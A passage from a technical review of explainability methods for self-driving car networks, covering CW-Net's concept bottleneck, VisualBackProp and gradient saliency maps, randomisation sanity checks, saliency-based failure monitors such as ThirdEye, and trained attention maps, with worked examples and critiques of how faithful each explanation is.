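Each unit in cᵢ stands for a type of driving situation, such as "close to another vehicle" (CLOSE), "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) or "close to cyclist" (BIKE). The car now follows the candidate with the highest r′ᵢ. A screen in the car shows the concept values of the winning candidate as percentages.

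H, G and E stay frozen, so only C and R′ learn, and they learn together from two signals. The first is a set of labels for the situations in the training data. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the size of that dataset as 130 million examples, with several labelled concepts in each scene. Kenny and colleagues used a focal loss for the concepts, which in its standard form is

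−(1 − p)^q log p,

where p is the probability given to the correct label and q is a setting chosen in advance. The first factor reduces the weight of examples that the classifier already gets right. With q = 2, an example with p = 0.9 counts only a hundredth as much as it otherwise would. This is useful when some situations, such as meeting a cyclist, are rare and the common ones would otherwise dominate training.

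The second signal is the original planner's own choice. If the original planner picked candidate b, the usual form of the cross-entropy loss that Kenny and colleagues applied is

−log(exp(r′_b) / Σⱼ exp(r′ⱼ)).

The loss is small when r′_b is well above the other scores. With three candidates scored 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if the original planner chose the first and 1.41 if it chose the second. C and R′ together are therefore a surrogate for the original reward layer, and the method is policy distillation applied to one layer of the planner.

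The concepts can only explain a choice among the candidates. G proposes the candidates before any concept is computed, so if the car hits something because no candidate steered around it, the concept values do not show why.

### Driving performance and concept accuracy

Kenny and colleagues compared the planner with and without CW-Net in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a large benchmark made from recorded driving. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, though a little weak at starting from a standstill. They report that adding CW-Net changed every driving measure by less than 1%. Two of the errors for starting from a standstill changed by 1.1% and 1.3%, but both changes favoured CW-Net, so the conclusion that it didn't harm the driving still holds.

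The concepts were much less accurate. On held-out data, accuracy averaged 54% across all concepts, precision 23% and recall 77%. Precision is the share of the scenes a concept flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenes involve approaching a stopped vehicle. A concept with this average precision and recall would flag about 335 scenes, 77 correctly and 258 wrongly, and miss 23 of the true cases.

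A probable reason is that the encoders are frozen, which protects the driving but limits how good the concepts can get. In Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, training could reshape the whole network around the concepts, and these models did much better than a linear probe on an ordinary network. C resembles the probe, because it has to find "approaching stopped vehicle" in embeddings trained only to rank trajectories.

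### Parked vehicles and a traffic cone

For the road tests, an experienced safety driver took the car around a closed course and a private lot. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the study, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the published version also included data from public roads around Las Vegas. Tomov adds that the planner was an earlier, experimental version with known gaps, which made it a good subject for this kind of test.

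In one place the car kept stopping just before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers. The driver assumed that the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high value for CLOSE, and there were parked cars beside the road. He manually moved the car further away from them and switched self-driving back on. CLOSE fell and the car set off. This supports the parked cars as the cause, but it doesn't support the claim that CW-Net's concepts control the decision. According to a footnote in the preprint, the test used a variant of the architecture in which the concept classifier runs in parallel with the decision and doesn't feed into it, so the CLOSE value couldn't have caused the stopping.

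At another spot the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. ASV peaked shortly before each stop, though there was no vehicle ahead, so the researchers removed the cone and repeated the run. The car stopped in the same place, and its speed and ASV values followed nearly the same pattern over time. The differences between the two runs were 1.12 and 1.6, on a scale where random events differ by more than 200. Across the tests, ASV readings above 0.5 tended to coincide with a drop in speed.

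Removing the cone showed convincingly that the cone wasn't responsible. Kenny and colleagues also conclude that the planner "incorrectly detected a stopped vehicle", but the evidence for this is weaker. Everything else at that location, including the map and the route, stayed the same in both runs, and any of it could have raised the ASV value. Whether the unit was representing a stopped vehicle depends on how closely it matches its label.

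### Is the explanation causally faithful?

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because R′ receives only the concept values. They say that training each unit on its own label ensures that it represents one interpretable concept. In MIT News, Kenny says this causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". Tomov makes the stronger claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking.

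The first part of the argument is sound for the standard version of CW-Net. If ASV was high and R′ turned that value into a high score for stopping, the value helped cause the stop, even if there was no vehicle. An explanation added after the fact, such as a sentence from a language model, has no such causal link to the decision.

The screen shows "approaching stopped vehicle" when unit 12 is active. Training encourages the unit to match that label, but neither training nor the architecture guarantees that it does. At 23% precision, most alarms come from something other than what the label names. The preprint doesn't use the term "leakage", and its road tests changed the scene without editing any concept values.

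The formulas suggest that CW-Net needs some information beyond the labels. All the candidates in a scene share the same cars, cyclists and traffic lights, so a label that describes only the scene has the same value for each of them. If the concept units held nothing else, cᵢ would be identical for every candidate, all the scores would tie, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. Some differences between candidates fit the labels, since a trajectory that carries on approaches a stopped car more than one that brakes. But the second training signal rewards any difference that reproduces the original ranking, whether it fits the label or not.

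Suppose ASV has a raw score of 1.2 for a braking trajectory and 0.9 for one that keeps its speed, or 77% and 71% as probabilities. If R′ prefers higher ASV and the other concepts are equal, the planner chooses braking. The screen shows only the 77%, and the driver concludes that the car is braking for a stopped vehicle. But the rejected trajectory had nearly the same reading, and the planner chose braking because of the six-point gap. To learn why braking won, an engineer would need to see the concept values of both trajectories.

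The car drove well even with a concept classifier that produced more false alarms than correct detections. Those errors should have made it drive worse if its driving depended mostly on the concepts' named meanings. The result therefore also suggests that the units carry much of what R used to read from the embedding. This evidence is only indirect, because two planners can drive equally well without ranking the candidates alike.

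Engineers could measure it by rounding the concept values to yes or no, training a new reward layer on the rounded values, and checking how much its choices differ from the original planner's. They could also replay the traffic-cone scene with ASV held at a low value for every candidate; if the car still stops, ASV wasn't the reason it stopped.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) says that such a model's explanations are faithful only if it detects concepts properly and doesn't leak. By its published averages, CW-Net often falls short of the first condition, and its preprint doesn't test the second. Leakage is also an open problem in the wider field. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes another concept-bottleneck method whose developers have yet to solve leakage and suggest adding more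 bottlenecks to block it.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would apply to CW-Net and not to the original planner, as with any surrogate that takes over the driving. The original planner's reward layer could use everything in the embedding.

An inaccurate label may not matter much to a safety driver, who can treat a high ASV value as a warning that the car is about to brake whether or not the label is right. But an engineer trying to stop the planner from detecting stopped vehicles that aren't there could waste weeks if the unit was responding to something on the map.

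### The silent cyclist concept

In the most useful road test, the driver repeatedly approached a cyclist who was crossing, swaying or standing still, and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe to him. The car stopped every time, which suggested that it handled cyclists well, but the BIKE concept never became active, staying below 1% throughout. The driver noticed this and gradually became more careful, switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

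The researchers later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner's inputs had no suitable features for cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, but a separate rule-based safety system overruled it and stopped the car.

BIKE did not rise as the car approached the cyclist, although one would expect it to if the planner had been stopping for the cyclist. Either the concept classifier was missing something that the planner used, or something other than the planner was stopping the car. The difference matters greatly for safety, because in the second case only the backup system protects the cyclist.

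BIKE's near-zero reading alone couldn't show whether information about the cyclist had reached the planner's decision, because that information could have leaked through CLOSE or another unit. Only the later analysis of the planner's inputs and chosen trajectories ruled out leakage. The average recall of 77% doesn't help either, because recall could be much lower for a single concept that may have had few training examples.

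Kenny and colleagues also suggest that BIKE may have failed because the training data contained too few cyclists or because the focal loss was ineffective. Either could be true, but the missing input features alone would explain the failure. If they are the cause, more recordings of cyclists would help little without those features.

### The study with 120 people

The road tests involved one experienced driver, so Kenny and colleagues showed the three situations to 120 people online. One group saw the CW-Net explanation, and a control group saw a generic explanation of similar length. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone.

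The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it, where a higher rating means more agreement with the mistake. The standard deviations were 1.63 and 0.89, so the gap is about 1.6 standard deviations. This is a large effect and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The study measured whether people give up a false belief when they see evidence against it. The researchers picked the three situations because the explanation had corrected the driver in each, so participants never saw a misleading screen. With a precision of 23%, misleading screens should be common in ordinary driving. A person who learns to trust the screen in the cone case might trust it just as much when a false ASV alarm appears and the car is not going to stop. A natural next experiment would mix helpful and misleading readings and have people predict what the car will do.

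The published version partly addresses this. MIT News describes larger online studies, using real driving situations from Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour. Predicting behaviour is a better test than rejecting a mistaken idea, because predictions can be checked against what the car does next.

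## Tracing a steering decision back to image regions

CW-Net's screen can show only situations that its engineers have named. A saliency map marks influential pixels without needing named situations, so an engineer can at least check whether a steering network relied on the road or on something beside it.

The simplest pictures of this kind are activation maps, such as the 2016 images of PilotNet's first two layers, which show a clear outline for a road and mostly noise for a forest. Bojarski and colleagues took the noise to mean that the network found nothing useful in the forest image. That may be right, but the three later convolutional layers could combine weak, scattered activity into something that affects the steering. PilotNet also has no output for "no road". It produces a turning radius for every image, including the forest, and the maps don't show how it computed that number.

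The clear road outline isn't conclusive either. A convolution's output changes wherever the image changes, even if the weights are random, so a pale track between dark verges would probably leave an outline in an untrained network too. A bright feature map may also have little effect on the steering, because the weights connecting it to the next layer may be close to zero.

### VisualBackProp

Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, combined the maps from all the convolutional layers into one. Deep feature maps should contain less irrelevant detail than shallow ones, but they are very coarse. In one of the networks they tested, each of the deepest maps was a single row of 17 values. Shallow maps are sharp but respond to almost everything. Multiplying the two keeps the sharp detail only where the deep layers are also active. The method has six steps:

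1. Run the network on an image and keep every feature map after its ReLU.
2. Average the feature maps within each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
3. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the map one layer below.
4. Multiply the two maps, position by position.
5. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next map down, and repeat until the result is as large as the camera image.
6. Rescale the result so that its values run from 0 to 1.

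To enlarge a map, the program copies each value to every position the layer's kernel covered to compute it. Where the copies overlap, the program adds them.

Suppose a tiny network has 4 by 4 maps in its first layer and 2 by 2 maps in its second, with a 2 by 2 kernel that moves two positions at a time, so the copies don't overlap. The second layer has two feature maps. One has the rows (0, 4) and (0, 2), and the other has (0, 2) and (2, 0). Their average has the rows (0, 3) and (1, 1). The rest of the calculation looks like this:

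```
deep map     enlarged      shallow map     product

0  3         0 0 3 3       5 0 0 2         0 0 0 6
1  1         0 0 3 3       5 0 0 2         0 0 0 6
             1 1 1 1       0 4 0 2         0 4 0 2
             1 1 1 1       0 0 1 2         0 0 1 2
```

The largest values in the shallow map are the 5s at the top left, perhaps the sunlit edge of a wall. They become zero in the result because the deep map is zero there. The column of 2s on the right could be a lane line, and its upper half becomes the brightest part of the result. Dividing the result by 6 gives 1 for the two positions in the upper half of the line, 0.33 for the lower half, and 0.67 for the isolated 4.

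VisualBackProp takes less computing than running the network, because it reuses feature maps the network has already produced. One layer in the tests turned 96 maps into 128 with 3 by 3 kernels, which takes 128 × 96 × 9 = 110,592 multiplications for each position. VisualBackProp averages the 128 values at that position, adds at most nine overlapping copies and does one multiplication. On a laptop graphics chip, it took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. PilotNet processed 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, so a fast method was useful for a live display in the test car.

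### What VisualBackProp ignores

None of the six steps uses the fully connected layers, so a region that strongly activates the last convolutional layer can be bright even if the control head gives that activity no weight.

The theory in *VisualBackProp* has the same limit. It defines a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer by following every path of connections from the pixel to that layer:

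contribution = v × Σ Π (w·a / (a + b)).

Here v is the pixel's value, the sum covers all paths, and the product covers all connections along a path. For each connection, w is its weight, a is an activation and b is a bias that the ReLU unit subtracts. VisualBackProp instead computes something proportional to

v × Σ Π a,

which leaves out the weights. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small for small kernels, because each pixel then has few paths, and suggest that the two formulas may rank pixels in nearly the same order. That is a guess. Two paths are enough for one to have a large weight and the other a weight of zero, and VisualBackProp would treat them alike if their activations were equal.

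The map also doesn't show whether a region shifts the steering left or right. On a straight road, the left lane line might shift PilotNet's steering to the right, and the right lane line might shift it equally to the left. Both lines would be bright, and they might look much the same in a gentle bend, where one line has the stronger effect. So the map can suggest that the network used the lane lines, but it can't show why the car turned left rather than right.

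The published examples are still encouraging. Bojarski and colleagues trained two networks on 190,000 images from a public driving dataset, and the highlighted areas gradually settled on the lane markings. When the left marking disappeared from one frame to the next, the highlighting moved to the right marking. The networks learned to ignore horizontal markings on the road. On one sharp bend, the steering-wheel angle predicted by the network with the taller field of view was off by 20.74 degrees, and the map showed that the network was relying on a poor cue. The other network was off by only 0.13 degrees on the same frame.

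Bojarski and colleagues present the bad bend as evidence that poor cues coincide with large errors. But in three other frames the map marked other cars instead of the lane lines, and the errors were 7.72, 0.72 and 3.17 degrees. An engineer who treated every unusual map as a fault would have raised a false alarm on at least the second of these frames.

They also found that VisualBackProp's maps looked very similar to LRP's. Since LRP starts from the output and so includes the head, this similarity is some evidence that leaving out the head did little harm. The evidence is weaker if LRP's own maps depend little on the output, and Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, say that a drawback of LRP is that it produces very similar maps for images from different classes.

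A pixel map can't fully explain the steering of a network that also uses inputs other than images. *Deep Steering* (Chi and Mu, 2017) adapted VisualBackProp to a recurrent network that takes clips of 15 frames as input. Part of that network also receives the speed, torque and wheel angle from the previous step. If the network mostly repeated its last wheel angle, the map could still highlight the lane lines, because it can show only the influence of pixels.

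### Sliding the highlighted regions sideways

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tested whether the regions that VisualBackProp marks control PilotNet's steering. In their examples, the maps marked lane lines, the bases of cars, and the grass at the edge of a road. They also marked parked cars on a street without lane markings and, in one case, a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind the researchers believed had never appeared in the training data.

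For the test, the researchers split each image into two parts. The salient part contained every pixel above a brightness threshold in the map, plus everything within 30 pixels of those pixels. The rest was the background. They slid one part sideways while the other stayed in place, gave PilotNet the altered image, and recorded how much its output 1/r changed. They also slid the whole image for comparison. The published graph shows the median change over 200 images for a range of shifts to the left and right.

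Sliding the salient part of the image changed PilotNet's steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as sliding the whole image. Sliding the background had a much smaller effect. Because this test changes the input directly, it is much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map. In a typical frame, most of what PilotNet uses to judge its sideways position must lie in or near the highlighted regions.

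Units in the deep layers respond to wide areas of the image, so the team needed to add some margin around the highlighted pixels, and they chose 30 pixels by experiment. This margin may be too large for PilotNet's input, which is only 200 pixels wide and 66 high. If the 30 pixels are measured on that input, one highlighted pixel grows into a patch 61 pixels square, almost the full height of the image. The paper doesn't report how much of the image the enlarged regions covered. If they covered most of the road, almost any map that marked a few points on it would have passed the test. A fairer comparison would also shift randomly placed regions of the same size and shape.

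The test moves everything in the salient part of the image together, so if a lane line and a guard rail are both salient, it can't show whether the network steers by the line or the rail. It also isn't evidence that PilotNet responded to the construction vehicle. Checking that would require moving or erasing the vehicle alone.

Dozens of the 200 images could also have given quite different results without changing the median much, and an accident investigator is likely to be interested in one of those images. Sliding part of an image also creates gaps and false edges, but this happens when the background is moved too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

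### Gradient maps for a steering output

Another family of saliency maps uses gradients. The gradient ∂f/∂x measures how much the network's output f would change if pixel x became slightly brighter, and its sign shows whether f would increase or decrease. Computing it involves every layer, including the control head.

Grad-CAM applies this to feature maps. For each feature map Aₖ in the last convolutional layer, it averages the gradient of the output over all positions to get a weight αₖ. It then computes

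max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

at each position. It was designed for classifiers, where f is the score for a class such as "dog" and the maximum keeps only the evidence in favour of that class. Stocco and colleagues say that it doesn't work for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle.

The formula doesn't require a class, but its maximum discards evidence for left turns in PilotNet, where positive outputs mean right turns. Suppose one feature map detects the left lane line, with a weight of 0.02, and another detects the right line, with a weight of −0.02. If each has an activity of 5 where its line is, the sum is 0.1 at the left line and −0.1 at the right. The maximum removes the negative value, so the network appears to ignore the right line. An engineer can fix this by making a second map for −f and displaying the two in different colours. Together, the maps show which regions push the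 car right and which push it left, which VisualBackProp can't show.

However, Grad-CAM has much poorer resolution. In the network whose deepest maps are a single row of 17 values, it would produce 17 vertical bands, which can't separate a lane line from the sky above it.

Stocco and colleagues use SmoothGrad, which computes the gradient for each pixel directly. These gradients fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Stocco and colleagues use 20 copies, so each map takes 20 forward and backward passes through the network.

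All gradient methods measure the effect of a small change, which can differ from how much a region contributed. Like LIME's coefficient, a gradient can be zero for a car that the controller will soon brake for. A gradient can also be large for a unit that contributes little, which is partly why Bojarski and colleagues avoided gradients.

### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and computing the maps again. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal, because random weights erase that learning, but some maps barely changed. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes this result to "many" saliency maps and adds that maps also changed little when the training labels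 were random.

In the test's original experiments, plain gradients and Grad-CAM did respond to the random weights. The clearest failures were guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and its combination with Grad-CAM. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025), a set of slides from the car-parts maker Valeo, is therefore too sweeping when it cites the test and rates this whole family of methods as not faithful.

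Some maps may also be correct even though they look similar for a trained network and a random one. A convolutional network with random weights still responds to edges, and lane lines are often the strongest edges in a road image, so correct maps of both networks could show them. Such a map still loses most of its value to an engineer, because she can't use it as evidence that the network learned to follow lane lines if an untrained network produces the same map.

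VisualBackProp came out before the test, but part of the result follows from its definition. It doesn't use the fully connected layers, so randomising their weights would leave the map unchanged, even though the car would steer off the road. Randomising the deep convolutional layers should have a visible effect in some images. In the worked example, a random deep layer might be about equally active everywhere, so the enlarged map would contain only 1s and the product would equal the shallow map. The 5s on the sunlit wall would then become the brightest part. In an image without a wall, the change might be hard to notice.

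A map that passes the test can still be wrong for a particular frame. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention* cites follow-up research on driving networks in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges the driving policy never used, giving people "a false sense of security". Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn in their review that heat maps can be fragile and unreliable.

The test matters most when engineers compare maps of two versions of a network. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses saliency maps to study whether mirroring training images helps a steering network adapt to Australian highways, where people drive on the left. If the maps depended mainly on the edges in the image, they would look the same whether or not the network had adapted.

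### Do saliency maps reveal driving errors?

A faithful map is of little use for finding faults if good and bad decisions produce similar maps. Stocco and colleagues tested this with ThirdEye, a program that turns SmoothGrad maps into warnings. A version of PilotNet, originally called DAVE-2, drove the car in a simulator. ThirdEye computes maps for normal driving in sunshine and reduces each one to a single score. It then sets a threshold that only 5% of scores from normal driving should exceed, and raises an alarm whenever a later score exceeds it.

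They tried three such numbers: the map's average brightness, the average change from one map to the next, and the error of an autoencoder trained to redraw normal maps. In the test, the car left the road 349 times. Some of these failures came from bad weather or poor light, and the others from faults the researchers had deliberately introduced into the network or its training. The change score warned of 99% of the failures, up to three seconds in advance, with a precision of 44%. SelfOracle, an older monitor that looks for unfamiliar camera images without examining the network, caught 86% with a precision of 31%.

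*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) later retested both monitors on 265 failures, with less favourable results. It matched the warning periods to each recording's actual frame rate and used the best alarm threshold for each method. It also measured uncertainty in two other ways, by running the same network repeatedly with random units switched off ("dropout") and by training several networks separately. Both methods raise an alarm when the steering predictions disagree.

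| Monitor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye (change between saliency maps) | 24% | 88% |
| SelfOracle (unfamiliar camera images) | 60% | 79% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% |

About three in four of ThirdEye's alarms were false. Its best results came from the faulty networks driving in sunshine, where it caught 95% of failures and SelfOracle caught 57%. That makes sense, because the camera images look normal in those tests and only the network is faulty. But an ensemble of five networks beat ThirdEye on both kinds of failure, though it requires the developer to train and run all five.

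ThirdEye's success is also weak evidence that the maps highlight the right places. Average brightness doesn't depend on location. Neither does the change score as printed in the paper, because the formula averages the differences between consecutive maps without taking absolute values. If the bright area moved from a lane line to a tree and overall brightness stayed the same, the change score would be zero.

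Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, used scores that do depend on location, and tested them on three modern planners. Each planner receives images from six cameras and outputs a trajectory. Their program divides the images into small regions and looks for a set S that is both sufficient and necessary for that trajectory. If y is the original trajectory, the set's score is a weighted combination of two distances:

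−λ₁ × (distance from y when the planner sees only S) + λ₂ × (distance from y when S is hidden).

The program adds regions in the order that raises the score most, and each region's brightness in the map shows how much it raised the score. To save time, the program ranks large groups of regions first and then the regions within each group. Every step changes the input and reruns the planner, so the map depends on the planner's actual output. However, images with large parts hidden are unlike any the planner was trained on.

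Yang and colleagues then measured how evenly the brightness was spread over all the pixels, within each camera's image, and across the six cameras. They expected, and found, more risk when a trajectory depended on a small part of the scene. In recorded drives, the three measures together predicted whether the planned trajectory would hit something, with an AUROC of about 0.77. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collision case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. It was about the same on scenes held back from fitting. Simple measures of how many objects were visible and how they were arranged reached only 0.55 to 0.64.

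The scores were worse at predicting the size of an error. Their rank correlation with the distance between the planned trajectory and the human driver's was about 0.3. The 10% of held-out cases with the highest scores contained 40% to 42% of the worst 10% of trajectories, about four times as many as a random choice would. Each map took about 3 to 21 minutes to compute, depending on the planner, so for now the method can only check recordings. The tests were also open-loop.

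A monitor that uses information from inside a network should also outperform one that uses information available outside it. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this for monitors of internal activity, though not for saliency maps, on a planner and a program that maps lanes. For both networks, simpler monitors using the visible state and the network's predictions did better, and adding the internal activity gave no clear improvement. Yang and colleagues partly made this comparison for saliency scores, which still added information after they included ten further controls, among them the car's own motion.

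These monitors all reduce a map to a number for a computer, but an engineer usually looks at the map itself. Zablocki describes a study of whether people can find a fault in a driving network, a classifier that decides whether the car can turn right. Unknown to the participants, obstacles on both sides of the road influenced its answer. None of the 20 people who got no explanation found the flaw. Of another 20 who saw counterfactual explanations, which are edited images with a small, meaningful change that reverses the classifier's answer, 65% found it. No group saw saliency maps. A good map would presumably have highlighted the obstacles on the left, but people who expect a driving network to respond to all the traffic might not have recognised this as a fault.

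## Attention and feature maps trained to be readable

VisualBackProp and Grad-CAM draw their maps from finished networks that were not trained to be readable. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) could not get readable activation maps from CIL++, a camera-based network, even when it drove perfectly. The alternative is to train the network to drive and to produce a readable map at the same time.

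One way to make a network readable is to build in an attention layer. The layer computes a weight for every position in a feature map, and these weights form the attention map. It then multiplies the features at each position by that position's weight, so later layers receive little from positions with low weights.

### Attention weights in a steering network

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) puts an attention layer between PilotNet-style convolutional layers and a recurrent control head, an LSTM. The convolutions turn each image of 160 by 80 pixels into a grid 20 positions wide and 10 high, with 64 features at each position. For each position i, a small network computes a score from the features there and the LSTM's state after the previous frame. A softmax turns the 200 scores into attention weights αᵢ, which are positive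 and sum to one. The LSTM receives all 12,800 weighted features and outputs the inverse turning radius. Earlier attention models averaged the weighted features over all positions, which left only 64 numbers and discarded information about where things were. Keeping the positions separate made the steering predictions considerably more accurate.

The training loss is the absolute steering error plus λ times a penalty meant to spread the attention over more of the image. (As printed, the penalty is the sum over positions of 1 − Σₜ αᵢ, which equals 180 for every 20-frame clip whatever the weights are. A square is probably missing.)

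Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of recorded driving in California: 7 from the company Comma.ai, 8 of city driving from the online school Udacity, and 1 of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre (HCE). The table gives the average steering error in degrees on test data.

| Network | Comma.ai | HCE | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions and fully connected head | 2.54 | 1.27 | 4.12 |
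| Convolutions and LSTM | 2.58 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| With attention, λ = 0 | 2.52 | 1.18 | 4.15 |
| With attention, λ = 10 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 4.17 |
| With attention, λ = 20 | 2.44 | 1.20 | 4.19 |

Attention barely reduced accuracy, at least in this open-loop test. On Comma.ai, the network pushed most strongly towards wide attention performed best, so the best accuracy there did not come with a compact map.

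### Masking one region at a time

An attention layer has to let through anything that might matter, because later layers can't use what it blocks. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The network needs the features from those places to rule out a sign, and if there is no sign, the foliage may have no effect on the steering. Kim and Canny therefore added a second stage that checks each highlighted region:

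1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the image and blur it.
2. Scatter 500 random points over the map, more densely where the attention is higher, and repeat this over a series of frames.
3. Group points that lie close together in space and time.
4. Draw an outline around each group, set the pixels inside it to zero, and run the network again.
5. Keep the region if hiding it makes the steering prediction worse, and otherwise delete it from the map.

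This deleted 62% of the regions on the Comma.ai data and 58% on the HCE data. By this test, most of what the raw attention map highlighted didn't matter to the steering.

Attention overstates what matters partly because the network needs to check for signs, and partly because the weights must sum to one, so an empty road gets as much total attention as a crowded junction. Kim and Canny's network also computes a number between 0 and 1 that scales all the image features together. If that number fell to 0.02, the LSTM might steer almost entirely from memory, but the attention map would look the same.

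Even for a single position, the weight is only one factor in the product that reaches the LSTM. A weight of 0.1 on a feature of 5 gives 0.5, and so does a weight of 0.01 on a feature of 50. The LSTM may then multiply either product by almost zero. The map also shows position only approximately. With PilotNet's kernel sizes, the features at one position would depend on a window of 61 by 61 pixels, which is most of the image's height, but the map draws that position as a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

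Masking avoids most of these problems because it changes the image and reruns the network, but it can still delete regions that matter. On a straight road, a network might steer equally well by either lane line. Hiding one line then changes nothing, so the filter deletes both, although hiding both might send the car off the road. The 62% may therefore be too high. Masking regions in pairs would catch this, but eight regions make 28 pairs, and each pair needs another run. Like sliding parts of an image, masking also creates false edges that may alter the steering.

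Kim and Canny also describe the filter inconsistently. In their introduction, a region counts if hiding it affects the network's output, but in their method section it counts only if hiding it makes the prediction worse. Suppose a shadow shifts the predicted steering angle three degrees away from the human driver's. Hiding the shadow improves the prediction, so the second test would remove the shadow from the map and an engineer would not see the fault. It would be safer to measure how much the output changes in either direction.

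### The Attentional Bottleneck

*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) changes the network to make the attention itself selective. The network is ChauffeurNet, a Waymo planner that predicts the car's next ten positions. Its input is a stack of overhead images covering 80 by 80 metres, with separate images for the road map, the route, the traffic lights, other road users and so on. Adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet made its predictions worse, and the attention maps highlighted nearly everything that could matter.

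In the new design, an encoder turns the pictures into a grid of 50 by 50 positions with 128 features each, and an attention layer weights the 2,500 positions. A small network g then processes each position's weighted features αᵢxᵢ together with a code vᵢ for its location, and the planner adds up the results:

z = Σᵢ g(αᵢxᵢ, vᵢ).

So z is a single list of numbers for the whole scene. The training loss has no term for sparsity, but the sum still favours a sparse map. It mixes the features of an irrelevant parked car with those of a pedestrian on a crossing, and later layers can't fully separate them, so training can reduce the prediction error by giving the parked car almost no weight. In Kim and Canny's network, by contrast, the features of an irrelevant bush stayed in their own place, where the LSTM could ignore them.

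A detailed road map doesn't fit well into z. Kim and Bansal found that forcing it through z produced either dense attention maps or worse predictions. They therefore fed the road layout and similar inputs to the planner through a separate branch with no attention layer.

Kim and Bansal measured sparsity by the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ, which is 7.8 if the attention is spread evenly over all 2,500 positions, 3.0 if it is spread evenly over 20, and zero if it is all on one. In open-loop tests, the bottleneck produced much lower entropy than ordinary attention, and its predicted paths were slightly closer to the human driver's than those of the original ChauffeurNet. The path comparison was published as a bar chart without printed values, on a scale from 1.0 to 2.2 pixels of average error, which is 20 to 44 centimetres on the road.

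Adding the location codes made the maps sparser and aligned them better with objects. It also made the predictions slightly worse, though still better than ChauffeurNet's. Kim and Bansal write of "some tension" between the two aims.

The attention maps responded sensibly when the scene was edited. When the other vehicles were deleted from the input, attention moved from the cars ahead to a stop sign. In another scene, when the traffic lights were switched from red to green, it moved from the lights to the cars ahead. But at some intersections the map left out the oncoming lanes, and it was unclear whether the planner had ignored those lanes or the map had failed to show them. Information about the lanes can reach the planner through the separate branch without passing through the attention layer, so a dark area on the map doesn't prove that the planner ignored the road there.

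The separate branch also needs separate input pictures. In a camera image, cars and lane markings can occupy neighbouring pixels, so Kim and Bansal considered the split infeasible for a network like PilotNet. *Perceive, Attend, and Drive* (2020) used another form of sparse attention in an end-to-end model, and its abstract also reports safer planning.

### Attention trained to match labelled objects

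Porres and colleagues told the network directly where its attention should go. CIL++ uses a transformer, a network in which attention layers let every position draw on features from every other position. During training in CARLA, an open driving simulator, they made a mask of the objects a driver should notice, including vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and lane markings. They then added the loss

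Σⱼ Mⱼ log(Mⱼ / Aⱼ),

where Mⱼ is position j's share of the mask and Aⱼ is its average share of the attention in the last transformer layer. The loss is zero when the two match. The network needs no masks once it is trained. Porres and colleagues report better driving, especially when there was little training data, and more intuitive maps.

A map trained this way is weaker evidence of how the network steers, because it would highlight pedestrians even if they had little effect on the steering. The map could also stay dark over a billboard outside the mask that does affect the steering. This is possible because a standard transformer layer adds each position's old features to whatever attention brings in, and CIL++ then averages all positions equally before choosing an action.

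### Feature maps that cover different places

In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) trained the feature maps themselves instead of adding an attention layer. They started with TCP (Trajectory-guided Control Prediction), a network with one front camera that predicts both a trajectory and direct control commands, and added a "diversity loss". To compute this loss, the program converts each feature map into shares that sum to one over all positions, then multiplies them by the map's average activity relative to the most active map. At each position, it takes the largest resulting value across all maps. The loss is minus the sum of these largest values.

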